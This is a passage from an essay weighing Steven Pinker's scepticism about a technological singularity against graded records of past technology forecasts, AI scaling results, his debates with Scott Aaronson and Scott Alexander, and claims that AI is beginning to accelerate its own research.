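China is further ahead. EHang's pilotless EH216-S has type, production and airworthiness certificates, and the company's joint venture in Hefei received an operating certificate in 2025. A company executive quoted in *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (2026) counts over 5,000 passenger flights there. But the operator said in August that its trial flights were for invited customers and journalists and that the public could not yet buy tickets, according to *活力中国调研行* (2026) from the regional news outlet 大皖新闻. The flights were sightseeing trips that ended where they began. Xinhua's *Ride the Future｜Passengers share* (2026) gives a much larger total of nearly 100,000 flights in 23 countries, but does not separate passenger trips from tests. Air taxis are late, and public demand for them will remain unknown until tickets go on general sale.

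### The 2009 list

The examples Pinker gave Edge in 2009 now look much less like failures. Lab-grown meat went on sale in Singapore in December 2020, and American regulators cleared two companies to sell lab-grown chicken in June 2023. People still eat very little of it. It is expensive to make, and several American states have banned its sale, starting with Florida and Alabama in 2024.

LG launched an internet refrigerator in 2000, nine years before Pinker made fun of the idea, and Samsung has sold a line of them since 2016. Most households still don't have one. Streaming services now provide much of what people expected from interactive television, although viewers can seldom choose the plot. Offices handle most documents on screens but still print some of them.

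The technologies Pinker took from *2001: A Space Odyssey* have arrived to different degrees. Robotic probes have been visiting Jupiter since 1973, but no crew has gone. Surgeons can cool a patient and stop the circulation for a short operation, but this is far short of suspending an astronaut for months. The most relevant item is the film's "humanlike mainframe computers", a form of AI that Pinker listed among the revolutions that never happened. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, holds ordinary conversations from a data centre. It came about two decades later than its counterpart in the film, and how humanlike such systems are is a separate question, but few people would now list talking computers with unrealised technologies such as domed cities.

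Pinker also made a guess in 2009 about the effects of personal genomics. Sequencing a complete genome cost $350,000 then and costs a few hundred dollars now. He suggested that cheap genetic information might lead to personalised prescriptions, the elimination of a hundred genetic diseases and universal health insurance, but added, "But then again, maybe not." Doctors do use genetic tests to choose some drugs, but the other two changes have not happened, and 23andMe, the best-known company selling genetic tests to the public, filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. This is good evidence for Pinker's view that a technology's progress is easier to foresee than its effects.

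### Grading whole lists of forecasts

Several researchers have graded every item on a list of past forecasts. The best-known list comes from *The Year 2000* (1967), in which the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?") and counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

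About 45 per cent of the forecasts passed. The best-rated included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business, and the worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. The test was fairly strict. A rating of 3 meant "Not Yet", so if one of eight experts rated a forecast 3 and the other seven rated it 2, the average was 2.125 and it failed. Technologies that arrived after 2000 also count as failures, so the share that has arrived by now is probably higher.

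Albright found that about 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with 50 per cent or less in every other field. He suggested that computing was easier to predict because its capability was already rising and its cost falling steadily by 1967. This difference matters for the jetpack argument because Pinker's five examples are all vehicles or buildings, while a singularity would come mainly from computing. But the successful computing forecasts mostly described wider use of machines that already existed. Kahn and Wiener put "true" artificial intelligence on a separate list of 25 less likely possibilities.

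The forecasters were also far too confident. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, notes that they said they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates behind the main list. They might have meant something weaker than a 90 per cent chance for each item. But they described the 25 less likely possibilities as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", which means chances of up to 83 per cent. Muehlhauser infers that they gave the main list even better odds, and so expected about twice as many successes as they got.

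Military forecasts have scored much better. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, took 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five sources published in the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists graded them from 0 to 1, each judging only the subjects they knew. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, communication and other information technology averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Albright found the same pattern with different forecasters and a different period.

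Kott and Perconti, however, counted a forecast as true even if nobody had adopted the technology. It was enough that a working system had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in even experimental use anywhere in the developed world. By that standard, the jetpack, the flying car and the internet refrigerator have all arrived, but Pinker wrote about jet-pack *commuting*, which has not. A working system would be enough for Good's version of the singularity, but Kurzweil's also needs wide adoption.

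Timing makes as much difference. Kott and Perconti also describe a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, in which only 14 per cent of technology forecasts looking 11 or more years ahead succeeded. That study required the event to happen within 30 per cent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, so a twenty-year forecast failed if the invention came seven years early or late. Kott and Perconti did not penalise early arrivals. Their own figure would rise to 89 per cent if they counted every forecast that pointed to a promising line of research, and their 2025 paper, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, puts the accuracy at "76% or better", depending on the definition.

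### Lenient and strict graders

For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky commissioned the research firm Arb to check predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb collected about a third of their non-fiction and graded the predictions about events at least 30 years away. Asimov was right 44 per cent of the time, Clarke 47 per cent and Heinlein 32 per cent. Karnofsky chose the three because they were famous for their stories, not for correct predictions, which avoids the usual bias towards forecasters who got lucky.

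These percentages leave out predictions that Arb marked as ambiguous or near misses. If all of those count as wrong, Asimov's score falls to 35 per cent, Clarke's to 40 and Heinlein's to 28. Counting the ambiguous predictions as wrong is too harsh, but the near misses were wrong. Many predictions were also vague, and a grader who accepts "may well happen" as a prediction will record successes that a stricter grader would throw out. Some successes were predictions that something would *not* happen. Heinlein, for example, got credit for saying there would be no time travel, which isn't evidence of how often imagined inventions arrive.

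Asimov and Clarke scored slightly higher on the predictions that Arb considered difficult than on their predictions overall, but Heinlein got only one of 17 right.

Graders disagree widely about Kurzweil's record. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with him, put his accuracy at 86 per cent. On a strict reading of the list Diamandis cited, 59 predictions are clear enough to grade, and four of them, or 7 per cent, are correct. Karnofsky reports two other assessments, which used volunteers. In these, Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 were right about as often as wrong, while those for 2019 were wrong almost three times as often as right. Kurzweil had defended his singularity forecast by pointing to his record, but unless the record is graded very generously, it is too weak to support the forecast. One failed prediction, from 2001, was that within ten years medicine would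 be adding more than a year to human life expectancy every year.

Karnofsky argues that even a hit rate like Asimov's would justify taking forecasts of transformative AI seriously, and that today's forecasters work much harder than the novelists did. He is right that a one-in-two or even one-in-three chance of such a change would matter enormously. The extra work helps less if the forecast depends on one unknown number, such as the price of computing in 2050. Still, none of these studies supports taw's figure of zero for the singularity's reference class. They suggest that specific long-range forecasts fail about half the time, more often under strict grading, and less often when they are about information technology.

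### Forecasts about AI

Forecasts of human-level AI have done worse than that. Good's deadline of 2000 passed without an ultraintelligent machine. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Vinge's period, 2005 to 2030, has four years left.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based his forecast on hardware. In *Mind Children* (1988), he estimated that matching the brain would take 10 trillion calculations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Both came early. Virginia Tech built a machine of roughly that speed for about $5 million in 2003, and by 2017 a graphics card costing under $1,000 could match it. Neither machine could think like a person, because nobody had the software. This case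 fits Pinker's remark that processing power is not "pixie dust" that solves every problem.

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. More than a third placed its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, regardless of the year. Experts' predictions resembled those of non-experts, and predictions that had already failed resembled those whose dates had not yet passed. These findings give some support to Quiggin's joke that superhuman AI is always "20 years away", and they show that forecasters had little idea when human-level AI would arrive.

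Narrower forecasts are easier to check, and the early ones were usually too optimistic. In 1958 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would win the world chess championship within ten years, but no computer beat a reigning champion in a match until 1997. More recently, many forecasters have underestimated progress. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for MATH, a set of competition problems for secondary-school students. The forecasters expected the best AI score to be about 13 per cent in June 2022 and about 52 per cent in 2025. By the end of June 2022 the best score was 50 per cent.

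The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022. Its "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier questions, gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The AI specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025. The superforecasters were good at taking the outside view, but here it produced a less accurate forecast than the specialists' knowledge did.

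A list of technologies that arrived early is no more representative than Pinker's list of failures, and recent forecasts that were too optimistic are easy to find. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals are still hiring radiologists. Several carmakers promised driverless cars for about 2020, and most cars still need a human driver. A computer can check the answer to a mathematics problem in seconds, but using software in a hospital or on a city street also involves patients, pedestrians, insurers and regulators.

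## What AI progress since 2008 shows

The prediction that machines would hold conversations has come true, and unlike jetpacks, these machines are widely used. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 800 million people used ChatGPT each week. But a technology can succeed without causing a singularity. A singularity would require machines to speed up technological change, most likely by speeding up their own development.

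### What processing power supplied

In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest with AlexNet, a neural network. A neural network contains millions of numbers that a training procedure adjusts automatically. They trained AlexNet on 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two graphics cards made for video games. Its error rate was about 15 per cent, against 26 per cent for the runner-up. The basic method dated from the 1980s, but earlier researchers had lacked the pictures and computing power to use it on this scale. In this case, faster hardware did make an old idea work, with some help from new training techniques.

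The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used some 40 million times as much computation to train GPT-4, released in 2023. Moore's law alone would have given a factor of about 45 over those eleven years. Most of the rest came from companies buying thousands of chips, running them for months and designing new ones for this kind of arithmetic. Pinker's 2008 forecast of ten more years of Moore's law was reasonable, but it was a poor guide to how much computing AI would get, because that depended mainly on how much people were willing to spend.

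In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much language models improve with extra computing. A language model learns by predicting the next word in a text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. They found that loss falls in proportion to computing raised to the power of −0.05, as long as the model and the amount of text grow too. Ten times the computing therefore cuts the loss by about 11 per cent. The improvement is reliable, but each further cut of the same proportion takes ten times as much computing as the last. Quiggin had made the same point about weather forecasting.

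How much computing power achieved depended on how researchers used it. In 2022 DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size but learned from more than four times as much text, and it did better on nearly every test. That year OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained on human feedback to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Since 2024 the leading companies have added training on problems with checkable answers. A model tries many solutions, and the training reinforces whatever led to correct ones. Researchers had to devise each of these methods, and the models also relied on text written by billions of people.

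Pinker was right that processing power alone would not solve the problem. But the software came much sooner than his tone suggested, and programmers got it by training networks on text, not by using the brain scans Kurzweil had counted on. Cheap computing also let researchers test more ideas, so some of the better algorithms exist partly because of the hardware.

### "Better and better gadgets"

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker himself attributed AI's recent gains to faster chips and more data, not to a better understanding of how intelligence works, and he called each system an "idiot savant". His main argument had also changed, and unlike the jetpack comparison, it was about AI. He described intelligence as a collection of mechanisms, each containing knowledge of how to pursue some goals in some domains, rather than a single power that a machine could have without limit. "Understanding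 does not obey Moore's Law", he wrote, because people gain knowledge by testing explanations against the world.

Pinker developed the argument further in June 2022 in an exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, which Aaronson published as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* Pinker's two texts in the exchange don't mention jetpacks or domed cities. He defined intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment", and concluded that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments. He therefore expected no singularity, "just better and better gadgets".

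Aaronson had no general definition of superintelligence, so he gave an example. An AI that thought exactly as Einstein did, but a thousand times faster, would get from the physics of 1904 to special relativity in a few hours. Pinker answered that Einstein was often wrong outside his speciality, and that a constant speed-up hardly helps with a search that grows exponentially. If each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of possible theories, a machine a thousand times faster can search theories only about ten bits more complex in the same time, because ten doublings make 1,024. Aaronson replied that this missed the point, because the simulated Einstein would already have Einstein's knack for finding the right part of the search space before being sped up.

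Pinker's other objection is harder to answer. Faster thinking does not shorten experiments, so "speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold". If a research project is nine-tenths thinking and one-tenth waiting for results, thinking a thousand times faster makes the whole project only about ten times faster. The waiting limits how much science can speed up, though even a tenfold speed-up would be far outside historical experience.

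Some of what Pinker wrote in 2022 was soon out of date. He said nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or to write an article or a legal brief, except to show how well it could fake one. ChatGPT came out five months later, and people began using it for all three. He also doubted that larger models would stop making the silly mistakes that critics had found in GPT-3. But he qualified this with "perhaps" and admitted that his intuitions about what such networks could do had already proved wrong.

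Parts of Pinker's older argument reappear in a statement that appeared in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). He complains that people who fear AI ignore "the history of technology" and other knowledge from "outside the theater of the imagination", and that they build long chains of reasoning on one doubtful assumption after another. The first complaint is close to his 2008 remark about visualizing a future, and the second is the point about stories with too many steps.

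### The exchange with Scott Alexander

In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined on 26 September in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), saying that formal debates are a spectator sport, and set out his arguments in writing instead. They mostly disagree about whether AI could wipe out humanity, but the first of Pinker's four arguments also bears on the singularity. He argues, as he did in 2018, that any intelligent system is a mechanism "good at solving some problems but not others" and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

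Alexander answered on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). He wrote that he needs no theory of intelligence to see that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that at some point the series will surpass humans. By his account, Pinker first doubted that AI would get much smarter back in 2019, around the time of GPT-2, and doubted it again in the 2022 exchange. In a February 2023 interview with the Harvard Gazette, Pinker observed that AI at the time could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Since then, Alexander noted, an internal OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

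Whether Pinker was wrong to doubt exponential improvement depends on the measure. Loss has fallen slowly, but the length of the tasks that AI models can complete has grown quickly. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which a model fails half the time. For GPT-4, that length was about five minutes. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gives later figures in *Automating AI Research* (2026) of about six hours for the best model of 2025 and about twelve hours by the spring of 2026. The increase from five minutes to twelve hours is about seven doublings in roughly three years. Pinker was wrong on this measure, which is more relevant than loss to a machine that might do research.

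Alexander uses Pinker's own method of judging forecasters by their failed forecasts. His list has the same weakness as Pinker's list of jetpacks and domed cities, because an opponent picked the cases. Still, all three of Alexander's cases concern AI, the technology in dispute, and Pinker erred in the same direction each time.

Alexander also grants that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has a good argument for where. That is fair, but it only shows that we don't know of a ceiling. He argues that "smarter" means something for machines because the models that are best at translation are also the best at sonnets and political forecasting. But each new generation of models has had more computing power, more text and better training than the last, so its abilities would improve together even if separate mechanisms produced them. Similarly, cars have become faster, safer and more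 comfortable over the past century without having a general factor of car quality.

Pinker's long answer, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), came out on 23 November. It opens by pointing out that the year thought most likely in *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote in 2025, was about six weeks away. Pinker is joking about the date, though, and adds that the forecasters' median estimates were later. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical review of the exchange, gives him a point "for calling intelligence a mechanism, not an elixir", so his 2018 argument is still at the centre of his case. The failed futures have become at most a supporting theme.

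The new argument is better than the old one, but it also fails to justify Pinker's "never, ever". It rules out a machine that can solve every problem, but neither Good's argument nor Chalmers's requires one. Ever-better gadgets could include one that is good at AI research, which is all that Good's kind of singularity would need.

Douglas Hofstadter, who doubted in the 2008 *Spectrum* feature that a singularity would come within a couple of centuries, reacted very differently to the same models. Aaronson reports that in 2022 Hofstadter, like Pinker, was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities, but was "terrified" of how powerful its successors would become. In a 2023 podcast interview, Hofstadter said he had always thought machines as intelligent as people were possible but very far off, and that he no longer believed they were far off. This change of mind about timing is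 not quite the same as predicting a singularity.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI now does part of the work of building AI. Anthropic says that its model Claude already helps build more powerful AI and could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). In a lecture to the International Monetary Fund, published as *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (2026), Clark said that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years.

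Writing code is only part of the work, so ten times as much code doesn't mean ten times as much progress. If AI did a quarter of a laboratory's research instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1/0.75, or about 1.33, times as fast. At 90 per cent it would go ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. Most of the gain therefore comes when machines take over the last few tasks that people do, which may well be the hardest.

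Clark argued in May that many of an AI researcher's tasks, such as cleaning data or launching experiments, would take a person only a few hours, and that current models can work for that long. But METR's figure is the task length at which a model fails half the time. A model that reaches twelve hours will still get some shorter tasks wrong. People have to find out which ones, and as long as they do, the loop runs partly at human speed.

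Pinker's point about waiting for results also applies to AI research, though less strongly than to medicine or particle physics. AI experiments run on computers, so nobody has to recruit patients or build an accelerator, but training a large model can still take months and use many chips. An AI that launches an experiment in seconds still has to wait for the result. It could save time only by choosing better experiments, so that it needed fewer.

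Investors are betting that AI will learn to improve itself. In August 2026 Google announced that its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving to launch Discovery Loop, a company that plans to use its automated research system first on its own AI designs. Axios also mentions Recursive Superintelligence, which has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue self-improving AI. These ventures are evidence of what well-informed people expect, but large investments, which air taxis have also attracted, don't show that a technology will succeed.

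Even a model that could do all of the research would not necessarily start an explosion. Suppose that AI twice as good does twice as much research each month. The doublings will then speed up if each takes less than twice as much research as the one before, and slow down if each takes more than twice as much. Researchers have only rough estimates of this ratio for AI, and neither the amount of code nor the length of tasks measures it. METR's figures also rose while people were working on the models and spending heavily on chips. According to Robbins, Pinker argues in his November answer that AI depends on chips that people make and electricity that people generate. He presents this dependence as a safeguard against catastrophe, but it would also slow a loop that needed ever more computing.

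### Claims that it has begun

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started" (Fortune, 2025). In July 2026 he told a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity", which Zahn (2026) explained to ABC News readers as the point at which AI can improve itself. Elon Musk had been saying much the same since January, but his reason was that AI "is already superhuman at many things". That can't be enough for a singularity, because computers have been superhuman at arithmetic since the 1940s.

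The claim is premature if we use Altman's meaning. Axios notes that people still choose the research goals, check the results and run the computing infrastructure. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) reports that experts say no, because AI cannot yet make itself smarter. That reason is a little too strong if Claude is helping to build more powerful AI, as Anthropic says. But a model that helps build its successor under supervision is still some way from Good's machine.

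Clark made the most careful version of the claim, about science as a whole, in a lecture to the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok on 17 October. By the singularity he meant AI systems speeding up scientific and technical progress until people struggle to keep up, and he said that 2026 had brought "convincing evidence that it has now begun". His evidence included the Navier–Stokes solution, viruses researchers designed with AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment. Clark describes himself as both a narrator of these events and one of the people causing them.

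Some of these examples of AI doing science are spectacular, but Clark's definition concerns the overall pace of science. He told the same audience that for half a century most countries had needed more and more researchers to keep discoveries coming. Discoveries would have to arrive faster across many fields to show that this trend has reversed. Although Clark describes the singularity as beginning, he mostly predicts that this acceleration will happen "in the coming years".

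Economic growth does not yet show signs of a singularity. In January 2026 the International Monetary Fund forecast that the world economy would grow by 3.3 per cent that year, about as fast as in 2025. At that rate output doubles in 21 years, longer than the 15 years Hanson gave for the industrial era and far longer than the few months he thought possible after the next transition. But output would lag behind advances in AI. Axios points out that even if AI were improving explosively inside the laboratories, companies would still have to redesign their work and employees would have to decide when to trust the machines. Kurzweil's singularity would eventually have to show up in the growth figures, but Good's could be under way for some time before it did.
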